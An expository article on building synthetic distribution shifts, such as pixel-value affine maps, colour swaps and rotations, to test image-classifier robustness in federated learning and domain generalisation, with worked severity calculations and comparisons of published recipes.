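# Synthetic distribution shifts as robustness tests: affine transformations and colour remapping of image datasets

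## What a synthetic distribution shift is

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "bus" or "dog", to a picture. Developers usually measure its accuracy on pictures from the same collection as its training examples, and accuracy often falls when the pictures come from a different source or setting, such as another camera, hospital or season. A synthetic distribution shift imitates such a change. The researcher alters the images in a standard dataset with a known operation (a change of brightness, a rotation, a new set of colours) and measures how much the classifier's accuracy falls. Such tests are common in federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without pooling their data, and in domain generalisation, which looks for models that work on kinds of data absent from training.

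Three clients (participants in federated learning, such as phones) might each hold a copy of the same photograph of an orange bus. Client A has the file as the camera stored it, and one pixel on the side of the bus has red, green and blue values of (200, 120, 40) on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In client B's copy, software has multiplied every value by 0.8 and added 20, so the pixel becomes (180, 116, 52) and the bus looks flatter and greyer. In client C's copy, the red and blue values are swapped, so the pixel is (40, 120, 200) and the bus is blue. All three files are labelled "bus", and a person would agree with that label. But a classifier trained only on client A's pictures receives quite different numbers from B and C, and its training doesn't guarantee that it will give the same answer for them.

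The example assumes that each client distorts all its images in the same way. Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020) justify this assumption in *Robust Federated Learning* on the grounds that a device distorts all its pictures in much the same way, through its own intensity, contrast and brightness, which differ from those of other devices. They write the distortion as an affine map on pixel values, $x \to \Lambda x + \delta$, with a separate $\Lambda$ and $\delta$ for each client.

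### What shifts

Write $X$ for the image and $Y$ for its label. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution, which factors as $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$: how often each image turns up, times how likely each label is for that image. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it meets in the test. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, sort the differences between clients by the factor that changes:

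- In covariate shift $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Two people write the same words with different slant and stroke width.
- In label shift the mix of labels, $P(Y)$, changes. Kangaroos turn up in photographs from Australia and from zoos, and hardly anywhere else.
- In concept shift $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so that the same input deserves a different label. Labels for the sentiment of a sentence vary by person and region.

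The bus example is usually classed as covariate shift. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) gives groups of clients images rotated by different angles and calls the result "rotation covariate shift". Other papers describe much the same situation through $P(X \mid Y)$, the range of appearances within one class. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses "domain skew" for cases where $P(X \mid Y)$ differs between clients but $P(Y)$ does not. Both descriptions can apply to the same data. If clients have the same mix of labels and the same labelling rule but different distributions of images, then by Bayes' rule $P(X \mid Y)$ must differ too. Because the names overlap, it is better to compare papers by the operation they apply to the images.

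There is also a technical catch in saying that $P(Y \mid X)$ "stays the same". A dataset fixes a conditional probability only at inputs its distribution can produce, as Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, stress. If client A's distribution never yields an image with the pixel values of client C's blue bus, then A's labelling rule at that image is arbitrary, and so is any average difference between the two clients' rules. Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing training images $x_S$ with test images $x_T$ through optimal transport, roughly the cheapest way of moving one cloud of points onto the other. Concept shift then becomes the average distance between the label distributions within a pair:

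$$S = \mathbb{E}_{(x_S,x_T)\sim\gamma^*}\big[\,W_1\big(P_S(Y \mid x_S),\,P_T(Y \mid x_T)\big)\big],$$

where $\gamma^*$ is the optimal pairing and $W_1$ the distance. A synthetic shift brings a pairing of its own, because every altered image has an original with a known label. When a paper calls a colour swap a covariate shift, then, the sensible reading is that the label travels with the image through the operation. Even this can fail. If the task is to tell apart two species of bird by the colour of the breast, swapping red and blue may turn a good picture of one into a passable picture of the other.

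So far each client has altered all its images, whatever their labels. Suppose instead that client C swaps the colours of its buses but leaves its other vehicles alone. The swapped colours now predict "bus", so a classifier can learn the colours and ignore the vehicle. This is a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but not in the test domain. (Statisticians usually mean something stricter, a correlation without a causal link. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the moon.) Backgrounds and textures are common sources of spurious correlations in photographs, and Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, deliberately includes one by using colours that correlate with the label. An ordinary test set won't reveal the problem if its images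 come from the same source as the training images, because the correlation holds in both. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that a model relying on such a correlation will score well until it is used on data without it.

Unlike these definitions, the division into synthetic and natural shifts depends on how the difference arose. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the datasets contain only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has modified existing images specifically to test robustness. For example, a photograph of a bus taken at dusk belongs to a natural shift, while a noon photograph darkened by software belongs to a synthetic one. Their synthetic group includes noise, blur, simulated fog, changes of artistic style and adversarial examples,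 which are images with small alterations that an attacker computes to cause errors. The images in a natural shift need not be a fair sample of the world. The natural group includes ImageNet-A because its images are unmodified, even though its makers kept only the pictures that one particular network had got wrong.

### Federated learning and domain generalisation

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term "federated learning" for a way of training on phones without uploading their data. Their algorithm, FedAvg (federated averaging), works in rounds. The server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each client trains it for a few passes over its own images and sends back the updated model. The server then averages the updated models, weighting clients by their number of examples.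 If all clients take part, the new model is $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w^k_{t+1}$, where client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples and returns the parameters $w^k_{t+1}$. Averaging the parameters of two networks can produce a useless model, as McMahan and colleagues found with digit recognisers that had different random starting points. When the two networks shared a starting point, the average performed better than either of them, and FedAvg starts every round from a shared model. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, count FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms in practice, and describe production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Robustness experiments seldom involve real phones. Instead, the researcher splits a public dataset among simulated clients and applies a different operation to each client's images.

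Domain generalisation poses a similar problem without the privacy constraint. A domain is a group of images that share one distribution, and in these tests a client is often a domain. The learner gets labelled data from several domains and must then predict in another, from which it has seen no images, labelled or unlabelled. The simple approach is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the training data and minimises the average loss, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$, without treating domains differently. FedAvg trains differently but has the same objective, since the clients' average losses, weighted by $n_k/n$, add up to the pooled average. ERM has proved hard to beat. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets and found that ERM, carefully implemented, matched the state of the art. Recent comparisons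 on other kinds of data have mostly had similar results. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no alternative training objective that significantly beat ERM in aggregate. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, report only marginal gains overall on tasks that combine video, sound and other signals, though on electric motor faults the best specialised method reached 78.2% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for ERM. A new method therefore needs to be shown to outperform ERM on the task at hand.

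### Three questions a test may ask

With clients A, B and C, calling a classifier "robust" can mean at least three things, and papers do not always specify which one they measured.

The shared-model question is whether a single model works for all the clients that took part in training. The researcher trains on A, B and C together and tests on fresh images from each. Under covariate shift, one global model can in principle learn the labelling rule if it is common to all clients, as Avent and colleagues observe. Under concept shift, no single model can satisfy clients that label the same image differently, unless its input also identifies the client.

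A personalisation test measures whether training can fit a model to each client. Client C gets its own version of the model, which is tested only on C's images. A high score shows that the method works for B on B's grey images and for C on C's blue ones, but not how C's model would perform on B's images. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* uses this kind of test in its experiment with rotated images, where each client's test set follows the same distribution as its training set.

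A model may also have to handle a client that joins after training, such as a client D whose images have green and blue exchanged. In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) separate two gaps that a single test score combines. The out-of-sample gap is the rise in loss from a participating client's training images to new images from the same client. The participation gap is the further rise from those new images to the images of clients who never took part. If all clients share one distribution, the participation gap is zero by definition, but it can also be close to zero when clients differ. When Yuan and colleagues divided a set of handwritten digits among clients by label, as many experiments do, they found no significant participation gap, whereas dividing the same digits by writer produced a clear one. An experiment can therefore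 use very different clients and still be an easy test of how well a model handles unseen ones.

The personalised models in *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), a study of recognising people's activities from sensor data, were good for their own clients but poor as shared models. They scored above 0.8 on their own clients' data, but between 0.55 and 0.7 on a common test set that covered everyone, where the shared model scored 0.81.

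Tests on unseen clients also differ in how much information about the new client a method can use. *Representation-Aligned Multi-Scale Personalization for Federated Learning* (2026) withholds 20% of clients from training and then builds each a personalised model from a description of that client, which combines two of the questions. *FLUX* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) uses a new client's unlabelled images to choose among several trained models. Strict domain generalisation allows neither the description nor the unlabelled images. It also matters how different the new client is from the training clients. *Towards Instance-wise Personalized Federated Learning via Semi-Implicit Bayesian Prompt Tuning* (2025) withholds half the clients, and every method did substantially better on a multi-style image collection when the training clients covered more of the styles. A client D whose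 gain falls between A's and B's is a much milder test than one with a colour swap that no training client has.

### Why build a shift instead of collecting one

The main attraction of a synthetic shift is that the researcher knows what caused a change in accuracy. Client C's pictures differ from client A's only by one swap, so a drop in accuracy must come from the swap. Researchers can rarely isolate the cause this way with collected images. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a hypothetical dataset of faces in which someone has deliberately sampled older women and younger men. The sampling controls age and sex, but skin tone and many other unrecorded attributes may vary with them.

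A synthetic shift also has an adjustable strength. Client B's gain could be 0.8 or 0.3, and the choice can change the result of the test. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied seven levels of contrast change to photographs and found that the ranking of classifiers can change from one level to another. Testing at a single level or averaging over all seven would have missed this.

Transformed images can keep their original labels, provided that the operation leaves the object recognisable. A newly collected test set has to be checked by people, who make mistakes; Taori and colleagues mention doubts about label quality in ObjectNet, one of their natural test sets. The operation can also be applied to any dataset, including one of a few thousand medical scans for which no second hospital is willing to supply a comparison. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) even argues that synthetic corruptions make it unnecessary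 to photograph shifted conditions at all.

However, the designer of a method may also know the cause of the shift. A designer who knows that the test images are rotated can rotate the training images and score well, but that score is little evidence of robustness to other changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore disallow augmentation with rotations on their rotated digits, while allowing ordinary prior knowledge on datasets whose domains arose naturally. Real cameras do not come with a known $\Lambda$ and $\delta$, and a real change of conditions may not involve such a map.

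The evidence so far is mixed on whether a good score on a known operation predicts good scores on unknown ones. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that synthetic robustness was at most weakly predictive of natural robustness. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), which studies models that label every pixel of a scene, found a strong correlation between average scores on synthetic and real corruptions. However, it found only weak correlations for brightness, about the simplest pixel-value operation, and for fog when each was measured separately.

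## Building an affine shift of pixel values and setting its size

Take a grey image of four pixels, two by two, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Read row by row, it is the vector $x = (0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$. Under a pixel-value affine map $x \to \Lambda x + \delta$, each new pixel is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. Let

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = (0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1).$$

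The first pixel becomes $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.34$. The same arithmetic gives 0.46, 0.70 and 1.06 for the other three. The two off-diagonal entries of 0.2 blend the top two pixels, blurring them slightly. The entry of 1.2 raises the gain of one pixel, and $\delta$ brightens all four. The last value is now brighter than white, which causes a problem when the image is saved.

Many familiar operations have this form. Client B's change to the orange bus, multiplying by 0.8 and adding 20, has $\Lambda = 0.8I$ and the same offset everywhere. A diagonal $\Lambda$ gives each pixel value its own gain. Mirroring an image is also affine, since a permutation matrix can move each pixel value to its mirrored position. For real pictures the matrix is large. CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values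 each, so $d = 3{,}072$ and a full $\Lambda$ has about 9.4 million entries. That is too many to set by hand, so published tests either draw the map at random or use an optimiser to search for a harmful one.

### Three published recipes

The 2020 paper by Reisizadeh and colleagues does both. They split CIFAR-10's training images among 10 clients, 5,000 each, and rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1. Each client then got one random map for all its images:

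$$x \to (I + \tilde\Lambda)\,x + \tilde\delta, \qquad \tilde\Lambda_{ij} \sim \mathcal N(0,\ \sigma^2/d), \quad \tilde\delta_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\ \sigma^2), \quad \sigma = 0.01.$$

They used these random maps only in training. For the test, they took undistorted images and searched for the map that most increased the trained classifier's loss, with separate limits on the sizes of $\Lambda - I$ and $\delta$. The search took 100 steps of projected gradient ascent. Each step moved the map in the direction that increases the loss, then pulled it back inside the limits if it had left them.

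The same four researchers chose a much rougher shift two years later. Farnia, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *An Optimal Transport Approach to Personalized Federated Learning*, gave each of 100 clients a separate gain and a separate offset for every pixel:

$$x \to \mathrm{diag}(s)\,x + z, \qquad s_i \sim \mathrm{Unif}[0.5,\ 1.5], \quad z_i \sim \mathcal N(0, 1).$$

Each client uses the same $s$ and $z$ for all its pictures, and has 50, 100 or 500 of them to train on. The reported accuracy is an average over the clients' own distributions, so it measures personalisation.

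*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) simulates 1,000 clients with 1,000 images each, because it needs a large population to bound a model's loss on unseen clients. It returns to the form $(I + \Lambda)x + \delta$, with independent zero-mean Gaussian entries in both $\Lambda$ and $\delta$. Their standard deviation is 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 0.1 for EMNIST (handwritten characters) and 0.01 for ImageNet (a large photograph collection). The formula does not divide by $\sqrt d$, and the paper does not state the dimensions of $\Lambda$ or the pixel range.

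### How far a map moves an image

The parameters alone are a poor guide to severity. A more useful number is the distance a map moves an image, as a fraction of the image's own length:

$$r(x) = \frac{\lVert (\Lambda - I)\,x + \delta \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2}.$$

In the four-pixel example, the image has length 1.10 and the map moves it by 0.32, so $r$ is 29%. The matrix alone moves it by 0.17, or 15%. Papers more often report the Frobenius norm $\lVert \Lambda - I \rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is 0.45 here.

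For a random matrix, the gap between the relative change in the image, $\lVert Ex \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$, and the Frobenius norm of $E = \Lambda - I$ grows with image size. Suppose the entries of $E$ are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Each of the $d$ entries of $Ex$ is a sum of $d$ independent terms and has variance $s^2 \lVert x \rVert^2$, so $\lVert Ex \rVert$ is close to $s\sqrt d\,\lVert x \rVert$, while the Frobenius norm of $E$ is close to $s\,d$. The 2020 recipe uses $s = \sigma/\sqrt d$ with $\sigma = 0.01$, so the matrix moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 1% of its length, but the Frobenius norm is $\sigma\sqrt d \approx 0.55$.

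The offset in that recipe also has a norm of about 0.55. CIFAR-10 images on the −1 to 1 scale have a typical norm of about 28 (a root-mean-square pixel value near 0.5), so the offset moves them by 2%, twice as much as the matrix does. Together, the offset and matrix change a pixel by about 1.4 of the 255 steps between black and white, which is too little to see. The ten clients in the 2020 experiment therefore trained on nearly the same kind of data, and any difficulty in the test comes from the worst-case map applied afterwards.

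In the 2022 recipe the gains deviate from 1 by 0.29 on average (the standard deviation of a uniform variable of width 1), so they change an image by 29%. The offset is far larger. Farnia and colleagues give no pixel range for it, but in the same experiments they multiply pixel values by colours between 0 and 1, which suggests a 0 to 1 scale. On that scale a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30 and the offset has a length of about 55, so each client's images are covered by a fixed pattern of noise nearly twice as strong as the images themselves. On a 0 to 255 scale the same offset would be invisible, so every recipe should state its pixel range. The noise is also less of an obstacle than its size suggests, because it is constant within a client and can be removed by standardising each pixel over that client's images.

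The missing $\sqrt d$ in the 2025 recipe greatly affects the size of the shift. If $\Lambda$ is a full 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with entries of standard deviation 0.05, it moves a CIFAR-10 image by $0.05 \times 55.4$, or 277% of its length. The original picture would be barely visible in what looks like noise. If the recipe did include division by $\sqrt d$, as in 2020, the shift is 5%. If $\Lambda$ is instead a 3 × 3 matrix that mixes the colour channels of each pixel, the shift is about 9% without the division.

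It is hard to tell from the paper which of these Najafi and colleagues ran. The size of the ImageNet experiment is evidence against full matrices. At the usual 224 × 224 pixels, each of the 1,000 clients would need a $\Lambda$ with 23 billion entries, which would fill about 90 gigabytes. On the other hand, the literal reading gives 2.8 image lengths for CIFAR-10, 2.8 for EMNIST and 3.9 for ImageNet, and three unrelated settings would be unlikely to give such similar values by chance. The released code is worth checking before reusing the value 0.05.

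| For CIFAR-10 | Reisizadeh and colleagues | Farnia and colleagues | Najafi and colleagues, if $\Lambda$ is full and unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | identity plus Gaussian entries, s.d. $0.01/\sqrt d$ | diagonal gains from 0.5 to 1.5 | identity plus Gaussian entries, s.d. 0.05 |
| Offset per pixel, s.d. | 0.01 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Clients × images | 10 × 5,000 | 100 × 50, 100 or 500 | 1,000 × 1,000 |
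| $\lVert \Lambda - I \rVert_F$ | 0.55 | 16 | 154 |
| Movement through the matrix | 1% | 29% | 277% |
| Movement through the offset | 2% | about 190% | about 10% |

The last two rows suggest an ablation that takes little compute. In the first two recipes, the offset causes most of the change in pixel values, so a loss of accuracy attributed to "affine shift" may be due to adding a constant pattern. A conference reviewer of the paper by Reisizadeh and colleagues asked what would happen with offsets alone, or with only diagonal matrices. Testing the offset alone, then the matrix alone, then both shows how much each contributes to the loss in any recipe.

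### Random and worst-case maps of the same norm

The largest matrix norm that Reisizadeh and colleagues allow in one set of their CIFAR-10 tests is 0.4, less than the 0.55 of their random training matrices. That does not make the test milder than the training. A random matrix with Frobenius norm 0.4 moves an image by about $0.4/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.7% of its length. For a worst-case matrix the relevant fact is the inequality $\lVert Ex \rVert \le \lVert E \rVert_F \lVert x \rVert$, and a matrix can reach that limit. Choose any unit vector $u$ as the direction of the damage and set

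$$E = 0.4\; u\,\frac{x^{\top}}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

This matrix has rank one. It adds $u$ to an image in proportion to how much of the pattern $x$ the image contains, and it moves $x$ itself by 40%. The random matrix has the same norm but spreads it over 3,072 input directions, nearly all of it on directions orthogonal to $x$. The rank-one matrix therefore moves $x$ about $\sqrt d \approx 55$ times as far.

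A uniform change of contrast has $\Lambda = cI$, so $\lVert\Lambda - I\rVert_F = |c - 1|\sqrt d$. On a CIFAR-10 image, this norm would be 11 for Client B's gain of 0.8, and a limit of 0.4 rules out any uniform contrast change above 0.7%. The accompanying limit on the offset, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le 1$, permits a uniform brightening of about two steps in 255. A classifier can therefore pass this test without being tested on a contrast change that a person could notice. The limit of 0.4 does allow a strong change along one pattern, such as stretching each image's average brightness by 40% while leaving the differences between its pixels unchanged.

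No client suffers the full 40% on all its images, however, because they share one map. Write $M = \frac1m\sum_j x_j x_j^{\top}$ for the matrix of average products of pixel values over the client's $m$ images. The mean squared movement is $\mathrm{tr}(E M E^{\top})$, which for $\lVert E \rVert_F \le \varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $M$. Relative to the mean squared length of the images, this gives

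$$\text{root-mean-square movement} \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}(M)}{\mathrm{tr}(M)}}.$$

The fraction under the root is the share of the images' total energy that lies along their most common pattern. If it were 1, all the images would be multiples of one picture and the full 40% would be possible. If the energy were spread evenly over all directions, the worst-case map could shift the images no further than a random one. If the share is 30%, the limit is about 22%.

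The pixel range matters here too. CIFAR-10 values average about 0.47 on the 0 to 1 scale, with a standard deviation near 0.25, so uniform brightness holds at least 78% of the energy and the limit rises to 35% or more. The permitted change grows from about 14 to about 48 brightness levels out of 255, although the value printed in the paper is still 0.4. On the −1 to 1 scale, the average pixel is close to zero, so this brightness component mostly disappears.

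The attacker wants to cause mistakes, not just to move the images, and the change that makes the classifier label a cat a "dog" differs from the one that makes it label a lorry a "ship". In an appendix, Reisizadeh and colleagues replace the size limit with a penalty and show that the best map then has $\Lambda - I$ proportional to the average of $g_j x_j^{\top}$ over the client's images, where $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss at the distorted image. For a single image, this average is the rank-one matrix above, but for 5,000 images it has 5,000 terms that partly cancel. A map fitted to a handful of images is therefore much more harmful to those images than one fitted to a whole client, so a paper should report how many images shared each map.

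A search for the most harmful affine map can also stop before finding it. A reviewer of the paper by Reisizadeh and colleagues had a similar concern about ordinary adversarial perturbations. Two defences of different strength scored about the same against them, so the reviewer suspected that the attack was weak. For affine maps, a reasonable check is to restart the search from several random maps and keep the most harmful result.

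### A bound for the whole distribution

So far the unit of measurement has been a single image or a client's collection. Reisizadeh and colleagues also bound the distance between the distribution of images before the map and the distribution after it. They use a Wasserstein cost, the price of optimal transport from one to the other, where moving an image from $x$ to $x'$ costs $\frac12\lVert x - x' \rVert^2$. If $\lambda$ is at least the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbb E[XX^{\top}]$, then

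$$W_c\big(P_X,\ P_{\Lambda X + \delta}\big) \;\le\; \max\{\lambda, 1\}\,\big(\lVert \Lambda - I \rVert_F^2 + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2\big).$$

The proof uses the fact that the Wasserstein cost is a minimum over all ways of pairing original images with distorted ones, so any particular pairing gives an upper bound. Pairing each image with its own distorted copy gives the bound $\frac12\,\mathbb E\lVert (\Lambda - I)X + \delta \rVert^2$. Since $\lVert a + b \rVert^2 \le 2\lVert a \rVert^2 + 2\lVert b \rVert^2$, this is at most $\mathbb E\lVert(\Lambda - I)X\rVert^2 + \lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The first term equals $\mathrm{tr}\big((\Lambda - I)\,\mathbb E[XX^{\top}]\,(\Lambda - I)^{\top}\big)$, which is at most $\lambda\lVert\Lambda - I\rVert_F^2$. Replacing the coefficients $\lambda$ and $1$ by $\max\{\lambda,1\}$ gives the theorem.

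Their method, FedRobust, trains against a simulated opponent that picks the worst map for each client and is penalised by $\lambda(\lVert\Lambda - I\rVert_F^2 + \lVert\delta\rVert^2)$ for the map's size. By the theorem, this penalty is at least as large as the Wasserstein cost when $\lambda$ is large enough. The training objective is then a lower bound on the loss against an opponent penalised by the Wasserstein cost itself.

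A lower bound is a weak guarantee, because the loss can be large even when the bound is small. The size of $\lambda$ is also open to question. If the most common pattern in CIFAR-10 holds 30% of the energy, as supposed above, the largest eigenvalue is about $0.3 \times 28^2 \approx 235$. Reisizadeh and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by validation from six values between 0.1 and 50, all below this estimate.

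The bound is a tight measure of severity for some maps but nearly useless for others. With the same eigenvalue of 235, a rank-one matrix of norm 0.4, aligned with the most common pattern and with no offset, gives a cost of 19 when each image is paired with its own distorted copy, and the bound is 38. For the random training maps of 2020, the cost of that pairing is about 0.2, and the bound is 144. The bound depends on the matrix only through its Frobenius norm, so it has to hold for the worst matrix with that norm. A researcher who builds the shift has every image and its distorted copy, and can more easily compute and report $\frac12\,\mathbb E\lVert(\Lambda - I)X + \delta\rVert^2$ directly.

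Even that number can overstate the change in the distribution. Suppose a collection contains the mirror image of every picture in it. Mirroring every picture changes nearly all of them substantially, and $\lVert\Lambda - I\rVert_F^2 = 2d = 6{,}144$, but the collection stays the same, so the true Wasserstein cost is zero. The cost in the theorem also doesn't account for labels. A map with a small cost can still change some pictures enough that they belong to a different class, so calculating the cost doesn't replace inspecting the transformed images.

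### Clipping and rounding

An affine map with an invertible $\Lambda$ loses no information in exact arithmetic, because $x = \Lambda^{-1}(x' - \delta)$ recovers the original. But ordinary image files hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving a distorted image loses information by clipping values outside that range and rounding the rest.

In the four-pixel example, clipping reduces the last value from 1.06 to 1. Inverting the map then gives $(1 - 0.1)/1.2 = 0.75$, not the original 0.8. All original values from 0.75 to 1 become 1, so no method can tell them apart afterwards. Rounding loses less information. Client B's gain of 0.8 reduces 256 levels to 205, so original values of 202 and 203 both become 182. A gain of 0.3 leaves only about 77 levels. If $\Lambda$ mixes pixels, inverting it multiplies the rounding error by up to $1/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor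 by which $\Lambda$ stretches any vector. For the blur in the example, this factor is 0.6, so errors can grow by two thirds.

The 2020 training maps are so small that rounding would restore about a quarter of all pixel values exactly, and more than half if the map had no offset. The 2022 maps are so large that clipping would destroy much of the image content. With clipping on a 0 to 1 scale, an offset above 1 makes a pixel white whatever its original value, and a sufficiently negative one makes it black. About a third of the pixel values would be the same in all of a client's pictures, and so carry no information. Farnia and colleagues don't mention clipping, and the recipe makes sense only on floating-point arrays, which can hold values below black and above white.

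Leaving out clipping is defensible, but it makes the test easier for some methods. FedOT, the method in the 2022 paper, learns an affine correction for each client. An exact correction of this form exists for unclipped arrays, but clipping makes the shift non-affine, and no exact correction remains. The meta-reviewer of the paper by Reisizadeh and colleagues called the restriction to affine maps a key weakness and asked whether the result extends to more general settings. Clipping is a mild extension that takes one line of code. A fair comparison runs the test with and without clipping and reports the fraction of pixel values that clipping changed. In a worst-case test, the search must also include clipping, because otherwise it optimises the map for images that the classifier never receives.

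### Severity as a curve

Testing at a single severity shows little about how methods compare, since a small shift may leave them all equal and a large one may make them all fail. Reisizadeh and colleagues plot accuracy against the permitted size of the worst-case map. In one set of plots they hold the offset limit at 1 and raise the matrix limit, and in the other they hold the matrix limit at 0.4 (0.6 for the MNIST digits) and raise the offset limit. Because the fixed limit is always above zero, even the left end of each curve shows accuracy under a shift. Accuracy on undistorted images therefore belongs on the plot as a separate point.

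Random maps allow a simpler design. Draw $\Lambda$ and $\delta$ once for a client, then use

$$\Lambda_t = I + t(\Lambda - I), \qquad \delta_t = t\,\delta$$

for a range of $t$ starting at 0. Before clipping, the movement of every image is exactly proportional to $t$, and the direction of the distortion stays the same along the curve. The horizontal axis should show the measured movement, either as a fraction of image length or in steps out of 255. The second unit is safer for comparing papers. Image length depends on where a paper puts zero, and on the −1 to 1 scale a uniformly mid-grey picture has almost no length at all.

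Each severity needs more than one draw, for reasons that depend on the recipe. With a full random matrix in 3,072 dimensions, two draws from the 2020 recipe differ in severity by only a percent or two of its value. Their effect on a classifier can still differ, because one draw may disturb a pattern that the classifier relies on. With a simple map, such as one gain and one offset for the whole image, severity varies widely. A gain drawn from 0.5 to 1.5 may be 0.98 for one client and 0.55 for the next, and averaging their accuracies hides how each client was affected.

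The theory of Najafi and colleagues gives an idea of how many draws are enough. Each client in their setting is an independent draw from a population of possible clients. They test $K$ clients with $n$ images each, using a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, and for every threshold $t$ at once, the share of the whole population with a loss of at least $t$ is no more than

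$$\Big(\text{share of tested clients with loss} \ge t - \sqrt{\tfrac{\log((K+1)/\alpha)}{2n}}\Big) \;+\; \sqrt{\tfrac{\log(2(K+1)/\alpha)}{2K}}.$$

The last term arises because only $K$ maps were tested. At $\alpha = 0.05$ it is 55 percentage points for 10 clients, 20 points for 100 and 7 points for 1,000. Two reviewers of the paper by Reisizadeh and colleagues objected to the use of only 10 clients because real federations are far larger. The bound adds a statistical objection, since testing 10 random maps gives almost no information about how often another would do serious harm. Using more images per client does not reduce the last term, because it shrinks only the correction to the threshold. With a fixed amount of computation, a test of random maps should therefore use many clients with a moderate number of images each, and show the spread of accuracy across clients at every point of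 the curve.

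## Building a shift from rotations and other geometric transformations

The affine maps in the last section changed pixel values. A geometric affine map acts on pixel positions instead. It sends the point $p = (x, y)$ to

$$p' = Ap + t,$$

where the 2 × 2 matrix $A$ can rotate, scale or shear the picture and the vector $t$ slides it across the frame. Six numbers fix the whole map. For an anticlockwise rotation by an angle $\theta$, with $y$ pointing up,

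$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix rotates the image about the origin, which here is the bottom left corner. Setting $t = c - Ac$ makes it rotate about its centre $c$ instead. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so the coordinates run from 0 to 27 and $c = (13.5,\ 13.5)$. For a 30° rotation, $t = (8.56,\ -4.94)$, and the pixel at (20, 18) moves to (16.88, 20.65).

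There is no pixel at that position, so for each pixel of the new image, software applies the inverse map to find the source position and takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it. The new pixel at (17, 21) comes from (20.28, 18.25), so the old pixel at (20, 18) gets 54% of the weight and three neighbours share the rest.

Like mirroring, a rotation is an affine map of the pixel values, and a very large one. A quarter turn of an MNIST digit has $\lVert\Lambda - I\rVert_F = \sqrt{2 \times 784} \approx 40$, compared with the limit of 0.6 in some of the MNIST tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues.

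### Two tests called Rotated MNIST

In domain generalisation, Rotated MNIST has six domains, with the digits turned by 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°. Models are tested on each domain after training on the other five. The four middle angles each lie between two training angles, 15° from both, while 0° and 75° require extrapolation. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results, ERM scored about 99% on each middle angle but 95.6% at 0° and 96.7% at 75°. An average over the six domains mostly measures interpolation, so the two end angles are worth reporting separately.

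In clustered federated learning, the same name refers to a different test. Methods in this field group clients with similar data and train one model per group. In *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, Ghosh, Chung and colleagues (2020) made four copies of the 60,000 training digits, rotated them by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and divided them among 1,200, 2,400 or 4,800 clients. Each client received digits at a single angle. Their Rotated CIFAR has only two groups, at 0° and 180°, and 200 clients with 500 photographs each.

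Their algorithm, IFCA, keeps one model per group. In each round the server sends all the models to the participating clients. Each client measures the loss of every model on its own images, trains the one with the lowest loss and returns it, and the server averages the models within each group. On the digits IFCA reached 94.2% to 95.3%, compared with 86.7% to 89.7% for one shared model. On the photographs it reached 81.5%, compared with 77.9% for the shared model. At test time each new client also used the model with the lowest loss on its test images. Measuring that loss requires labels, so these scores depend on having labelled data from each new client.

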